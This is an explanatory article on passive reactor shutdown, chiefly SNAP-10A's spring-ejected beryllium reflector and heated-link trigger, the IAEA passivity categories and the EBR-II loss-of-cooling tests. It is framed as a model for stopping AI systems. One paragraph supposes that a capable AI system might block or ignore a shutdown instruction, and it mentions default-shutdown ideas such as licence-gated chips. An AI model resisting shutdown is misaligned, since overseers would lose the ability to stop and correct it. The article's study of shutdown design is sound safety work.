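# Passive Reactor Shutdown as a Model for Stopping AI Systems

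## What makes a shutdown passive?

A passive shutdown stops a machine by means already built into it, such as gravity, a compressed spring or the expansion of hot metal, without outside power or continuing control. Nuclear engineers use the term for reactors, which can overheat until the core melts if they keep running when they should stop. SNAP-10A, a small reactor that the United States launched into orbit in 1965, is an unusually simple example. Its chain reaction depended on a beryllium reflector around the core, so ejecting the reflector ended the reaction permanently. People concerned with AI safety have asked whether a comparable design could stop an AI system that does not cooperate. Making the comparison requires some reactor physics and a clear distinction between "passive", "fail-safe" and "inherently safe", which are separate properties that people often confuse in everyday usage.

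### Chain reactions and reflectors

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a slow neutron, it can split, releasing energy and an average of 2.42 new neutrons. These neutrons can split more nuclei, creating a chain reaction, but many are absorbed by steel, water or uranium-238 without causing fission, or leak out of the core. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons produced by fission in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the generation before. When k is 1, the reactor is critical and the reaction continues at a steady rate. When k is below 1, the reactor is subcritical and the reaction dies out. When k is above 1, the reactor is supercritical and the reaction grows.

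A worked example in the US Department of Energy's training text *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* starts with 1,000 neutrons. A few early fissions raise the number to 1,040. While these neutrons slow down, 140 leak out of the core and uranium-238 captures 180. Another 100 leak out after slowing down, and materials other than fuel absorb 125. That leaves 495 for the fuel, which yields 1,000 new neutrons, so k is exactly 1.

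This core loses 240 neutrons to leakage in every generation, and its chain reaction could not sustain itself if it lost more. If 100 more neutrons escaped at the first stage and the proportions through the remaining steps stayed the same, only about 889 neutrons would start the next generation, and k would be 0.89.

Reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, measures how far a reactor is from critical. It is zero for a critical reactor and negative for one whose reaction is dying out. A k of 0.998 gives a reactivity of about −0.002, and the leaky core above has a reactivity of −0.125.

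Engineers often convert these decimals into dollars. One dollar is a reactivity equal to β, the small fraction of neutrons that arrive seconds or even minutes after fission, as the fragments of split nuclei decay. Nearly all the neutrons appear at once. At plus one dollar, these immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction without the late ones, and power can climb as fast as they multiply. *Reactor Kinetics Summary*, a text on how reactor power changes over time, calls this state prompt critical. The online reference article *Emergency Shutdown* takes β as 0.006 and gives −0.09, or minus 15 dollars, as an example of the combined reactivity of all the rods in a pressurized water reactor. By the same conversion, the leaky core is at about minus 21 dollars.

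Larger reactors lose a smaller share of their neutrons to leakage, as the DOE text notes. Fission occurs throughout a core's volume, while neutrons escape through its surface, and halving a core's width doubles its surface area per unit of volume. A small enough core cannot reach k = 1 on its fuel alone, so designers surround it with a reflector, a material whose nuclei scatter some of the escaping neutrons back in.

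A chain reaction can be stopped without putting anything into the core. A 2020 International Atomic Energy Agency review of passive shutdown systems for fast reactors lists three common ways of lowering reactivity: adding a material that absorbs neutrons, removing or rearranging fuel, and increasing neutron leakage. If a core is critical only because of its reflector, moving the reflector away increases leakage enough to make the core subcritical.

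### Taking a shutdown apart

By the late 1980s, reactor designers often used "passive" and "inherent" without defining them. The IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (TECDOC-626, 1991) was an attempt to settle the meanings. It describes a safety device as having at least two states, normal and safe, and needing three things to move from normal to safe: a signal or physical change to start the move, a force to carry it out, and a means of continuing to operate in the safe state. A device is passive if it supplies all three itself and active if it needs external inputs.

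It helps to divide the starting signal in two, since the quantity that a device measures and the event that sets it off can come apart. Any shutdown then has four parts:

- what the system senses, such as temperature, coolant flow or neutron level;
- the trigger, meaning the event or signal that starts the shutdown;
- the stopping action, with the energy that drives it;
- the state in which the system ends up.

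In a Curie point latch, an electromagnet holds a neutron-absorbing rod above the core. Part of the magnetic circuit is an alloy that abruptly loses its magnetism at a known temperature, its Curie point. If the coolant leaving the core gets too hot, it heats the alloy to that temperature, the magnetic force collapses, and the rod falls into the core under its own weight, making the core subcritical.

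If a thermometer, a computer and a relay that cuts the current replaced the alloy, the sensing and the trigger would become active, but the rod would fall as before. The IAEA review makes this distinction when it recommends simple heat-operated switches to give "passivity in triggering" to shutdown systems that are already passive in action.

The state a reactor ends up in matters as much as the mechanism that shuts it down. In one design that the IAEA review covers, a seal melts and gas pressure drives lithium-6, a strong neutron absorber, into the core, which then stays subcritical permanently. In a related design, the lithium expands into the core as it warms and draws back as it cools, so the effect reverses. Even a subcritical reactor produces heat, because the fragments of split nuclei keep decaying, and another system has to remove that heat.

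"Passive" describes where a shutdown's trigger and energy come from, while "fail-safe" describes what happens after a particular failure. Under the IAEA definition, that failure must lead directly to a safe condition, so a design that reaches safety only because a backup system switches on does not qualify. Calling a device fail-safe also means little without naming the failure, because a device can be fail-safe against a power cut but not against rust.

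Inherent safety is a much stronger claim. It means that the designers have eliminated the hazard, so there is no shutdown to analyze. The 1991 document gives the example of a plant that contains nothing combustible, which is inherently safe against fire whatever else goes wrong. A power reactor of practical size will always contain radioactive fission products and their decay heat, so the document concludes that nobody should call a whole reactor "inherently safe". It also asks that every definition pass a "sanity test" by not counting Three Mile Island or Chernobyl as inherently safe on the information available before their accidents.

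The term "inherent safety" is also used more loosely. *Passive Shutdown Systems for Liquid Metal-Cooled Fast Reactors* (Qvist, 2017) defines it as a plant staying in a safe condition solely through the laws of nature. A sufficiently well-designed falling rod might meet that definition, even though the hazard it guards against remains.

Passive devices can fail. The 1991 drafters first considered "no moving parts" as the test of passivity, with a footnote for exceptions. They agreed that a rupture disc (a plate that bursts at a set pressure) should count as passive, but some objected to including check valves, which they thought might not be reliable enough. The group eventually chose the absence of external inputs as the test, reasoning that reliability depends on design, manufacture and maintenance, so a passive or an active device can be reliable or unreliable. Passivity removes some causes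 of failure, such as a power cut or an operator who does nothing. The document names structural failure and "willful human interference" among the causes that remain.

### The four categories of passivity

Because few devices are passive in every respect, the IAEA document sorts them into four categories, from the most self-contained to the least.

| Category | Signal from outside | Moving fluid | Moving mechanical parts | Example |
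|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | Metal cladding that keeps fission products inside the fuel |
| B | No | Yes | No | Borated water that enters the reactor when a pressure balance breaks down |
| C | No | Sometimes | Yes | Spring-loaded relief valve |
| D | Yes, to start the action | Sometimes | Sometimes | Control rods that fall by gravity after an automatic trip signal |

The categories rank devices by how fully their designers applied the passive principle, not by overall quality. The document acknowledges that active systems can control a process more precisely.

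Category D matters most for shutdown. The document describes it as "passive execution/active initiation", meaning that an outside signal may start the process, which then runs by passive means. To keep the usual advantages of passive systems, the document sets conditions on how the process starts. The energy must come from a store, such as a battery, compressed gas or raised water, and not from continuously running generators. The only active components allowed are controls, instruments and valves, and a valve that starts the system must work in a single action on stored energy. The last condition is that "manual initiation is excluded".

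Taken alone, that phrase would exclude any system that a person activates, but the context makes it less strict. The document lists the conditions in an appendix, as criteria "such as the following" that are "generally imposed". The formal definition of a passive system, in the main text, does not mention human operators and requires only that any active components play a very limited part in starting the passive operation.

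IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) calls the agency's 1991 document the most common reference for classifying passive systems, but defines a passive system more broadly, as one that is "automatically or manually initiated". A reactor that stops by gravity after an engineer presses a button is therefore passive by the 2023 definition, but falls outside category D by the 1991 conditions. The broader sense is more useful for comparing reactors with other machines. In this sense, a shutdown is passive if its stopping action needs no outside power or continuing control, and whether the trigger is also passive has to be checked separately in each case.

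### A rod on an electromagnet

The most familiar passive stopping action is a control rod hanging from an electromagnet. *Control Rod Malfunction at the NRAD Reactor* (Maddock and Johansen, 2010) describes one at a 250-kilowatt research reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. The reactor has three control rods, each able to shut it down alone. An electromagnet holds the top of each rod, and a drive mechanism moves the magnet up and down. To stop the reactor, the operator presses a switch that interrupts the current, and the rods fall into the core. A power cut also makes the rods fall, even if no operator is present. According to the University of Manchester's *Control rods*, a short public explainer, rods that drop in a power cut stop the reaction within four seconds.

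The Idaho operators could also stop the reactor by using the drive motors to lower the rods into the core. This method needs power, but if the power failed halfway through, the magnets would release the rods and they would fall into the core anyway. If the rods were bolted to the motors instead, they would stay where they were when the power failed, and the reaction would continue. Engineers call a shutdown that needs power "energize to trip" and one that happens when power is removed "de-energize to trip", and only the second is fail-safe against loss of power.

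That protection has limits, and one of them appeared at the Idaho reactor on 30 September 2008. When the operator pressed the switch at the end of a routine run, two rods fell but the third stuck. Two more presses made no difference, and the rod dropped only when the operator held the switch down, some 40 seconds into the shutdown. The other two rods had already made the reactor safe, but finding the fault kept it shut for six months. The engineers suspected leftover magnetism and found none; the voltage in the magnet coil died away within about 20 thousandths of a second, as it should. They fitted a new drive mechanism, but the rod stuck again after three weeks of intermittent running. The cause was a buildup of corrosion in the drive mechanism. Cutting the current had removed the magnet's pull, as designed, but gravity still had to overcome the corrosion.

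The switch made the problem slightly worse because it sprang back when the operator let go. This restored the current, so the magnet could again hold a rod that had not yet moved. For designs of this kind, the IAEA review suggests a magnet that cannot reconnect even if someone restores the current.

A fault can also shut down a reactor when there is no danger. On 2 October 1975, an electrical disturbance shut down a research reactor at Cornell University during steady running, and the staff then could not restore current to the safety rod's magnet. Circuit tracing revealed a short, as the Cornell paper *Failure of control rod support at magnet assembly* records. Nothing dangerous had been happening in the reactor, so this was a spurious trip, or false stop. A design that stops whenever its current fails will produce some of these.

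### Stopping on command and stopping by default

The electromagnet suggests a further distinction, based only on what triggers the shutdown. A commanded shutdown happens only if a stop signal arrives and something carries it out, whereas a shutdown by default happens unless fresh permission to continue arrives in time. An everyday example of shutdown by default is the dead man's handle on a train, which applies the brakes unless the driver keeps hold of it.

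Under commanded shutdown, the machine keeps running if the stop message is lost. Shutdown by default requires a message to keep the machine running, so losing that message stops it, perhaps for no good reason.

A rod held up by an electromagnet lies somewhere between the two. It needs steady current to stay up, which looks like permission that must be constantly renewed. But as long as the power is on, the rod stays up even if the operators fall asleep. If shutdown were truly the default, the rod would stay up only while a person or instrument kept confirming that all was well.

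Accelerator-driven reactors come closer. Their cores are subcritical by design, with k at about 0.95, and run only because a particle accelerator keeps supplying neutrons from outside. At that value, each supplied neutron starts a chain that totals about 20 neutrons, including itself, before dying out (1/(1 − 0.95) = 20). When the beam is switched off, the reaction fades. According to the IAEA review, the difficulty with present-day accelerators is keeping them running, not stopping them.

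Whether a shutdown happens by default is independent of whether its stopping action is passive. If a timer expires and then has to start a motor, the shutdown happens by default, but the stopping action is active. If a rod falls by gravity only after somebody sends a signal, the shutdown is commanded, but the stopping action is passive.

Most ways of switching off an AI system are commanded, meaning that a person gives an instruction and software, hardware or other people have to carry it out. A capable system, or whoever is running it, might block or ignore the instruction, so people ask whether engineers could make stopping the default, for instance with chips that need a fresh cryptographic licence to keep computing.

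## How did the SNAP-10A reactor stop?

SNAP-10A stopped when four springs pushed away the beryllium that reflected escaping neutrons back into its core. The springs needed no electricity, but a metal band held them back, and the main device for breaking the band was an electric heater. The reactor therefore had a passive stopping action but an active main trigger. Two backup triggers needed no electricity, but one worked only if the coolant grew cold and the other only if the spacecraft fell back into the atmosphere.

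### A core that could not run on its own

From 1957 the United States developed a series of small reactors called Systems for Nuclear Auxiliary Power, or SNAP, for long missions in space and for remote places on Earth. Atomics International, a division of North American Aviation, built SNAP-10A for the Atomic Energy Commission. Most of the design details below come from Atomics International's *SNAP 10A Reactor Design Summary, Revision 1*, issued in October 1964.

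The core consisted of 37 fuel rods in a steel vessel about nine inches across. It produced 39.5 kilowatts of heat, which a liquid alloy of sodium and potassium carried to thermoelectric elements. These devices turn a temperature difference directly into current, and they produced at least 525 watts of electricity.

The core was so small that about 40% of its neutrons would have escaped without a reflector, compared with 24% in the worked example above. A beryllium sleeve about two inches thick scattered enough of them back to keep the reaction going. The sleeve included four beryllium half-cylinders, called control drums, that could turn. When the drums were turned outward, they left gaps that let neutrons escape, and the reactor's reactivity was minus $5.60.

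Startup began when small explosive charges pulled the pins that locked the drums. Springs snapped two of the drums inward at once, adding $4.30 of reactivity, and motors turned the other two by half a degree every 150 seconds. The design called for the reactor to go critical after about seven hours and reach operating temperature two hours later. After three days the controller would switch off, and the reactor would regulate itself for the rest of the year. Each extra degree Fahrenheit removed about 0.29 cents of reactivity, so the reaction slowed as the core warmed and sped up as it cooled. This kept the power plant simple, but it also meant that a SNAP-10A left alone would keep running.

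### Two halves, a band and four springs

The sleeve had two halves, each hinged at the bottom and resting against stops near the top. A steel band around both halves, also near the top, held them in place with about 165 pounds of tension. Two compressed springs under each half pushed upward, each with about 85 pounds of force at operating temperature. When the band parted, the springs swung the halves outward. After the halves had swung about 15 degrees, the hinges separated and the halves left the reactor, although their electrical wiring still tethered them to it.

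The designers' main worry about the springs was self-welding. Clean metal surfaces pressed together in a vacuum can bond, and a bonded hinge might hold a reflector half in place after the band was gone. Ceramic coatings reduced the risk, and the springs supplied about twice the turning force needed to break the strongest bonds that Atomics International thought possible. Springs also weaken slowly when hot. Even with the strongest bonds and a pessimistic rate of weakening, the company expected the springs to work for at least 100 years after startup. With bonds of the strength it expected, they would work for several thousand years.

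The band's weak point was a hollow cylinder of heat-resistant nickel alloy, about three-sixteenths of an inch across, with a wall eight thousandths of an inch thick. A tungsten coil inside heated the cylinder to about 1,700°F (930°C). The alloy softened, and the springs that kept the band taut pulled the cylinder apart. The heater ran on 22 to 28 volts. At 22 volts, breaking the cylinder took about 15 seconds and less than 1,400 joules.

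At the Idaho research reactor, cutting the current made the control rods fall. SNAP-10A instead needed current to break the band that held its reflector in place. This energize-to-trip design was not fail-safe against a power cut, but nobody could reattach the reflector in orbit. If the band had released it whenever the power failed, the first brief power cut would have ended the mission.

### Explosive bolt or heated link?

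According to the engineering reports, the heated link held SNAP-10A's band together, although the designers had first chosen an explosive device. Popular accounts often describe an explosive bolt instead.

*Zirconium Hydride Reactor Control Reflector Systems Summary Report* (Horton and Kurzeka, 1972) describes how the design changed. The engineers considered an explosive pin-puller, a solenoid latch and a heated switch. They picked the pin-puller because it was light and simple and could withstand heat and radiation. Later they turned to a heated link made of two cylinders joined with a low-melting braze, but they could not make the brazed area uniform from unit to unit. Their final version was a single thin-walled tube, which needed no braze. They fired it 19 times in the last stages of development and made it the reference design for SNAP-10A.

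The reactor that went into orbit almost certainly carried the heated link, not an explosive bolt. In its final report on component testing, from May 1966, Atomics International describes a band with a "fusible link" that opens after 30 seconds of heating and 1,800 joules. It adds that the differences between the parts it tested and those on the flight units were "trivial and almost non-existent". This is weaker evidence than a parts list for the unit in orbit, but the difference between a bolt that explodes and a tube that melts would hardly be trivial.

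SNAP-10A also carried explosive charges, which released the control drums, the heat shield and the bellows that gave the coolant room to expand. The popular story may have started with these charges or with the abandoned pin-puller, but that is only a guess.

### What could switch on the heater

Three signals could start the heater. Before liftoff, controllers could send a command through the umbilical cable connecting the vehicle to the launch pad. In orbit, they could send one by radio whenever the spacecraft was within range of a ground station. The third signal came from an onboard circuit that responded automatically to low voltage.

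Ground controllers armed the automatic circuit after the reactor had settled into steady running. The arming relay latched, and no later command could disarm it. From then on, according to Atomics International, the sequence ran as follows:

1. Two sensors monitored the spacecraft's 28-volt supply. If it fell to 22.75 volts, both had to respond before anything else happened.
2. A one-minute timer started. If the voltage recovered within the minute, the sensors and timer reset.
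3. If the voltage stayed low, a signal told the Agena, the spacecraft that carried the reactor, to switch to a set of end-of-life batteries. A one-hour timer started, which gave the recorders time to collect data on the failure.
4. At the end of the hour, a relay latched and sent current to the heater.

In the company's 1966 account, the radio command acts directly on that last relay. One passage of the 1964 summary puts the two timers in the path of the radio command as well, so the design may have changed in between.

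The low-voltage circuit relied on a chain of sensors, timers and relays that all had to work, and the last step needed power. It looks a little like shutdown by default because the loss of a healthy signal started the chain. Engineers found faults in the chain during testing. One timer failed under radiation because of its lubricant, so they changed how they lubricated it. For a one-year mission, Atomics International estimated a 0.6% chance that the timer would act falsely or fail to act, and a 0.2% chance that the heated link would fail.

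The shutdown system sensed a fall in voltage, which shows that a power plant has stopped being useful, not that it has become dangerous. The spacecraft also had detectors for lost coolant, for coolant leaving the reactor below 780°F (415°C) and for coolant leaving it above 1,285°F (695°C). These triggered the recording of data for transmission to the ground, where people could decide what to do, but none of them ejected the reflector. Protection against overheating depended on those people and on the core's own loss of reactivity as it warmed.

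The automatic shutdown was mainly a way to end the mission. The planned orbit would last about 3,800 years, long enough for the fission products to decay before the reactor came down, provided the reactor had stopped producing new ones.

### Backups that needed no electricity

The first backup was a steel rod about a foot long, attached to the pipe that carried hot coolant out of the reactor. The rod sat inside a tube of molybdenum, a metal that expands much less than steel. A notched stud joined the rod and tube at one end and pinned together two overlapping ends of the reflector band.

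As the reactor warmed up for the first time, the steel rod expanded more than the molybdenum tube and slid freely. At about 925°F (495°C), a ring snapped shut behind a step on the rod and kept it from sliding back. Only a hot reactor could arm the device this way, so it could not release the band on the launch pad. If the pipe later cooled, the rod shrank more than the tube and came under tension. At about 500°F (260°C), the tension broke the stud and released the band.

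The rod responded to two failures, coolant that stopped flowing and coolant that leaked away. In both cases the outlet pipe would cool, even if the fuel grew hotter at first. The sensing, the trigger and the stopping action were all passive. But the rod reacted only to cold, so it offered no protection if the pipe got too hot.

The flight unit very likely carried this rod, though neither Horton and Kurzeka nor Atomics International explicitly says so in the passages considered here. Horton and Kurzeka leave the rod out of their description of SNAP-10A, listing only the heated link and the melting of the band on re-entry. But in a later chapter on shutdown mechanisms, they describe it as the backup chosen for the heated link. Atomics International also counts the rod as part of the shutdown system, reports tests of two examples for 1,000 hours each, and includes it among the parts qualified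 for flight. The company's remark about trivial differences is further evidence that the rod was aboard.

The second backup was the heat of reentry, which would melt the steel band about 285,000 feet (87 kilometres) up if the reflector was still in place. The 1964 summary mentions a brazed joint in the heated link that would melt slightly earlier, but the final link was designed to avoid brazing, so this detail may be left over from the previous version.

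| What starts the release | What parts the band | Is the trigger passive? | Needs electricity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command by cable or radio | Heated link | No | Yes |
| Low voltage for one minute, then a one-hour delay | Heated link | No | Yes |
| Coolant pipe cools to about 500°F | Rod breaks a stud | Yes | No |
| Friction with the air on re-entry | Band melts | Yes | No |

In the IAEA's scheme, the rod and the melting band fit category C, while the heated link is at best category D.

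Atomics International described the arrangement as a network of parallel release devices and concluded that it was extremely reliable. But the parallel paths met at the band, and from there they all depended on the same two reflector halves moving on the same hinges. A strong enough weld could therefore defeat all of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. During re-entry, the spacecraft's tumbling could throw off the halves even if the springs had lost their strength. The company acknowledged, however, that if the beryllium had welded to the vessel, the reactor would probably reach the ground more or less intact. It considered such welding extremely unlikely.

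### If the spacecraft had lost all power

A failure of the main electrical supply would not necessarily have disabled the heated link, because the Agena could switch to its end-of-life batteries. But the switch came only after the one-minute timer had run, and in tests the timer's speed control stopped working below 22 volts. The circuit would have had enough power to make the switch if the voltage had fallen slowly, but might not have if it had dropped suddenly to zero.

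If the batteries had failed too, the heater would have stayed cold and the band would have held. The rod would not have helped right away, because losing electricity would not have cooled the coolant. According to Atomics International, the coolant pump had its own built-in thermoelectric generator. The reactor also needed no controller by then. In a total blackout, the reactor would most likely have kept running at nearly full power, with nobody able to reach it.

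We can estimate how long SNAP-10A would have run from a study in the 1964 summary, which modeled a reactor that nobody shut down. In the study, the pump weakened over the years, micrometeoroids wore away the coating that helped the radiators shed heat, and the power declined. In the four cases that Atomics International calculated, the coolant stopped or nearly stopped between 32 and 70 years after startup. By then the outlet pipe would have been cool enough, or about to become cool enough, for the rod to break its stud. A meteoroid that punctured a coolant pipe would have had the same effect sooner.

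The study assumed that every safety device had failed. In that case, the loss of coolant flow would cut the reactor's power from between 2,600 and 6,000 watts of heat to between 82 and 370. The reaction would then fade very slowly and still be going at the end of the 3,800-year orbit. Even a sudden loss of all coolant at full power would not heat the fuel enough to damage it. SNAP-10A therefore needed a shutdown device to stop the reaction, even though an abandoned reactor would not have melted down without one.

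The design was therefore not fail-safe against a total loss of power. It was much closer to fail-safe against a loss of coolant, because the resulting drop in temperature would itself have broken the band.

### How far below critical

The 1964 summary, which gives one dollar as a reactivity of 0.008, reports that swinging the reflector halves out by seven degrees removed about $17 and ejecting them completely removed about $21. Seven degrees was the furthest the halves could be relied on to move while the launch heat shield was still on.

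A cautious calculation starts with the core at its most reactive, when it had a reserve of plus $3.00 at room temperature with all four drums turned in. A running reactor has a reactivity of zero because heat and fission products have used up the reserve, but some of it would return as the core cooled. After seven degrees of rotation, the reactivity is 3 − 17 = −14 dollars, or −14 × 0.008 = −0.112. By the definition of reactivity, k = 1/(1 − ρ), so k = 1/1.112, or about 0.90. Complete ejection gives −18 dollars, a reactivity of −0.144 and a k of about 0.87.

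| State of the reactor | Dollars | Reactivity | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, all drums in | +3 | +0.024 | 1.02 |
| Halves rotated by seven degrees | −14 | −0.112 | 0.90 |
| Halves ejected | −18 | −0.144 | 0.87 |
| Bare core in air, as listed by Atomics International | −21 | −0.168 | 0.86 |

The last two rows should agree, since both describe a core without its reflector. The company presumably rounded the effect of ejection or measured it from a different starting point. The first edition of Atomics International's *SNAP 10A Reactor Design Summary* (December 1963) also gives a different starting reserve, $2.62, which would lower each calculated k by less than 0.003. None of these differences matters for the shutdown, because a reactor can't sustain a reaction at a k of either 0.86 or 0.87.

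At a k of 0.87, each generation of neutrons is 13% smaller than the last. A generation of prompt neutrons in this core lasted about 6.5 millionths of a second, so a burst of neutrons would shrink a thousandfold in 50 generations, or about a third of a millisecond. Delayed neutrons slow the final decline. By the usual approximation, fission power would fall to about a twentieth of its starting level as quickly as the reflector could move, and the rest would die away over the following minutes.

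Most of the effect came from the first seven degrees, so the springs only had to open a gap between the reflector and the reactor, not throw the reflector clear.

### Forty-three days in orbit

Atomics International's *Annotated Bibliography SNAP 10A Program* (1966) summarizes an early schedule that put the first flight in April 1963. The reactor was launched two years later, on 3 April 1965. An Atlas rocket and the Agena took it to an orbit about 700 nautical miles up, where it started on command. Horton and Kurzeka report that the motors adjusted the drums for 154 hours, about twice as long as planned, after which the reactor ran on its own.

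SNAP-10A supplied more than 500 watts for 43 days of a planned 90-day test, until its reflector came off in mid-May. Atomics International calculated that batteries delivering as much energy would have weighed more than 20,000 pounds, compared with 950 pounds for the reactor system, including its shield.

The company's 1966 report attributes the shutdown to "a failure of the spacecraft electrical system" and refers to a "loss of command thru over-voltage". Nothing was wrong with the reactor, so this was a false stop. It was also permanent because the reflector was gone.

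It is harder to establish which signal triggered the shutdown. The umbilical cable had been disconnected since liftoff, so it could not have carried the signal. The rod probably wasn't the trigger either, because a reactor running at its rated power would have kept the coolant pipe above 500°F. The remaining candidates are the radio-command circuit and the low-voltage circuit.

Horton and Kurzeka write that a signal from the Agena started the shutdown and that the reflector halves ejected "on command". This favours the command circuit, since the low-voltage sensors were in the reactor's own instrument compartment. An excessive voltage could have damaged the Agena's electronics and made them produce a false command, so the ground need not have sent one. But the same damage could also have pulled the supply below 22.75 volts, and the low-voltage circuit would then have shut the reactor down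 an hour later. The command circuit is more likely, but these accounts do not establish which circuit was responsible.

Before the flight, engineers connected an electrical mock-up of the reactor system to a mock-up of the Agena, ran four complete simulated missions, including the ejection of the reflector, and concluded that the two systems were compatible. After the flight, Atomics International wrote that interactions between the Agena and SNAP "can result in premature shutdown" and that the interface between them needed more work. The fault came from the equipment that could trigger the ejection mechanism. The mechanism itself had worked as designed, and telemetry showed no sign that its parts had welded together.

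### After 10,000 hours on the ground

The device was meant to work after a year, so 43 days was a short trial. In 1964 the company had noted that it could not yet test the safety devices after a year of heat, vacuum and radiation. A second reactor, identical to the flight units, soon provided part of that test. It ran in a vacuum chamber in an underground vault from 22 January 1965 until 15 March 1966, with more than 10,000 hours at full power.

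The operators shut this reactor down by turning the drums outward with their motors. They then switched on the heater in the link, and the band released. But as Horton and Kurzeka note, the unit had no ejection springs, and the reflector halves stayed in place.

In the ground test, the link worked after more than a year next to a running core. In orbit, the whole sequence worked, including the springs, but after only six weeks. Neither test included a complete ejection after a full year of operation, so the evidence that the springs and hinges would work at that age came from calculation and separate tests of parts.

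### When something else does the reflector's work

Ejecting the reflector stops the reaction only if the escaping neutrons do not return to the core. In orbit, nothing outside the core scatters them back, but on the ground, nearby water, soil or people may do so.

Atomics International measured or calculated the effect of many such surroundings, because workers had to assemble and move the reactor. The figures for the bare core, with no reflector at all, show how much depends on what is nearby:

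| Surroundings of the bare core | Reactivity in dollars |
|---|---|
| Air | −21.00 |
| One person standing next to it | −19.90 |
| One person wrapped around it | −14.00 |
| Several people packed around it | −1.70 ± 1.00 |
| Water on all sides, coolant still in the core | +1.30 ± 0.80 |
| Water on all sides and in place of the coolant | +6.30 ± 1.50 |

To estimate how much reactivity a person would add to a reactor with its reflector on, the engineers packed a pair of coveralls with 200 pounds of plastic pellets and paraffin, attached long rubber gloves for arms, and draped the figure over the reactor. The figure added about $0.85 of reactivity, or about $1.95 with its arms pushed into the spaces left by the drums.

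Water was far more serious. A core that had been $21 below critical would probably become prompt critical if surrounded by water. The company calculated that a bare core buried in wet sand would also go critical, at a moisture content of 26%.

Removing the reflector was therefore not enough to keep the reactor safe during transport. Workers replaced it with a shipping sleeve that had sealed empty compartments to keep water away and a layer of boron powder to absorb neutrons. With the sleeve on, the reactor's reactivity stayed at about minus $3 even if the reactor was under water and its coolant had been replaced by water. Engineers attached the sleeve to a dummy reactor and dropped them onto concrete from 15 feet four times, and the sleeve's compartments stayed watertight.

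The company also considered what might happen if a core survived re-entry and landed in a crater that filled with rain. The water would rise around the core and reflect neutrons back into it. In a crater much wider than the core, the reaction could restart at a depth of just under seven inches. If the crater wall was less than about four inches from the core, the thinner layer of water would reflect fewer neutrons, so the water would have to rise higher to restart the reaction. If the water rose too quickly, a burst of power would rupture the fuel. If it rose slowly, the core would boil the water away about as fast as the rain replaced it, and the reactor could run steadily until the rain stopped.

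The power would depend on how much rain the crater caught. In one example, the crater is five times as wide as the core and rain falls at three inches an hour. The crater would then collect about 75 kilograms of water every hour. Boiling that water away takes roughly 50 kilowatts, which is the limit Atomics International gives for this case and more than the reactor produced in orbit. The company stressed that the core could reach this power only if it landed in one piece, upright and open at both ends. If soil blocked one end, as was likely, the fuel would rupture above about 6 kilowatts.

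The designers did not expect a core to get that far, because they calculated that the reactor vessel would burn away by the time it fell to about 240,000 feet (73 kilometres). The fuel rods would then fall separately and burn up in the air.

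## How well has passive shutdown worked in other reactors?

Passive shutdown has worked well in tests designed for it. In 1986 an experimental reactor in Idaho lost its coolant flow at full power, and on the same day it lost its means of removing heat. Both times fission died away before anyone used the shutdown rods. Failures elsewhere have come from other parts of the system: latches that jammed before the rods could fall, a satellite that never reached its disposal orbit, and the heat that a reactor keeps producing after its chain reaction stops.

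### EBR-II without its shutdown rods

Argonne National Laboratory operated Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho from 1964. The reactor produced up to 62.5 megawatts of heat, nearly 1,600 times as much as SNAP-10A. Its core, two main pumps and a heat exchanger sat in a tank of liquid sodium. The pumps drove sodium through the core, which normally heated it from 371°C to 473°C. The heat exchanger passed the heat to a second sodium loop, which made steam for a turbine.

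On 3 April 1986 the operators cut power to the pumps in both loops with the reactor at full power. A loss of flow would normally trigger a scram, the rapid insertion of the shutdown rods, but the staff had bypassed that response. As the pumps slowed, the sodium spent longer in the core and grew hotter. The fuel, steel and sodium expanded, more neutrons escaped, and reactivity fell. *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II* (Chang, Mohr and colleagues, 1987) reports that the core temperature peaked after about 90 seconds and then dropped as fission power declined toward zero.

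They describe the reactor's behaviour with an equation in three variables:

Δρ = A·ΔP + B·Δ(P/F) + C·ΔT

Here P is power and F is coolant flow, each as a fraction of its normal value, and T is the temperature of the sodium entering the core. The ratio P/F determines how much the sodium heats up as it passes through the core. All three coefficients are negative, so a rise in P, P/F or T lowers reactivity. If the rods stay still, the three terms must add up to zero whenever the reactor settles into a new steady state.

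If the flow drops almost to zero while the inlet temperature stays the same, the terms cancel when P/F reaches 1 + A/B. Chang and colleagues put A/B at 0.1 to 0.25 for EBR-II, so the sodium, which normally gains about 100°C in the core, should gain only about 110 to 125°C. Since P/F stays that close to normal, the power must fall almost to zero along with the flow.

The danger was the peak temperature before the reactor settled, which was higher the faster the pumps stopped. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden et al., 1987) lists predictions for the hottest cladding, the steel tube around the fuel, with an allowance for uncertainty. From full power, the predicted peak was 604°C if the pumps took 600 seconds to stop, 672°C if they took 300, and 802°C if they took 95, as in the blackout test. The usual limit for such an event was 715°C.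 To justify exceeding it, the team heated fuel in furnaces and ran one fuel assembly hot inside the reactor until it failed. In the blackout test, the sodium temperature followed the central prediction and stayed well below any safety limit.

The reactor's power fell passively in the EBR-II tests, but the peak temperature depended partly on equipment that was not passive. Sumner and Wei (2012) explain in *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests* that after the electricity went off, spinning motor-generators kept driving the pumps through a clutch that still had its own power supply, so the pumps stopped slowly. A small auxiliary pump ran on a battery. The staff also left one automatic scram in place, set to act if the core got too hot.

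For the second test, the operators brought the reactor back to full power and stopped the secondary loop. The core's heat could then go only into the tank, so the sodium entering the core grew warmer. Taking this reactor from full power to zero adds about 30 cents of reactivity, and each degree of warming at the inlet removes about 0.7 cents, so a rise of about 43°C (30/0.7) should stop the reaction. Chang and colleagues report that the reactor approached a temperature 45°C above its starting inlet temperature. The sodium leaving the core never rose above its normal temperature.

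Thirty cents of reactivity is far less than the $21 that SNAP-10A lost with its reflector. Planchon and colleagues calculated that a control rod moving out of place during the loss-of-flow test could easily overcome the feedback and overheat the fuel, so the staff switched off the rod motors beforehand. The tests therefore showed that the reactor could survive a loss of cooling, but did not show whether it could survive a mistaken increase in reactivity.

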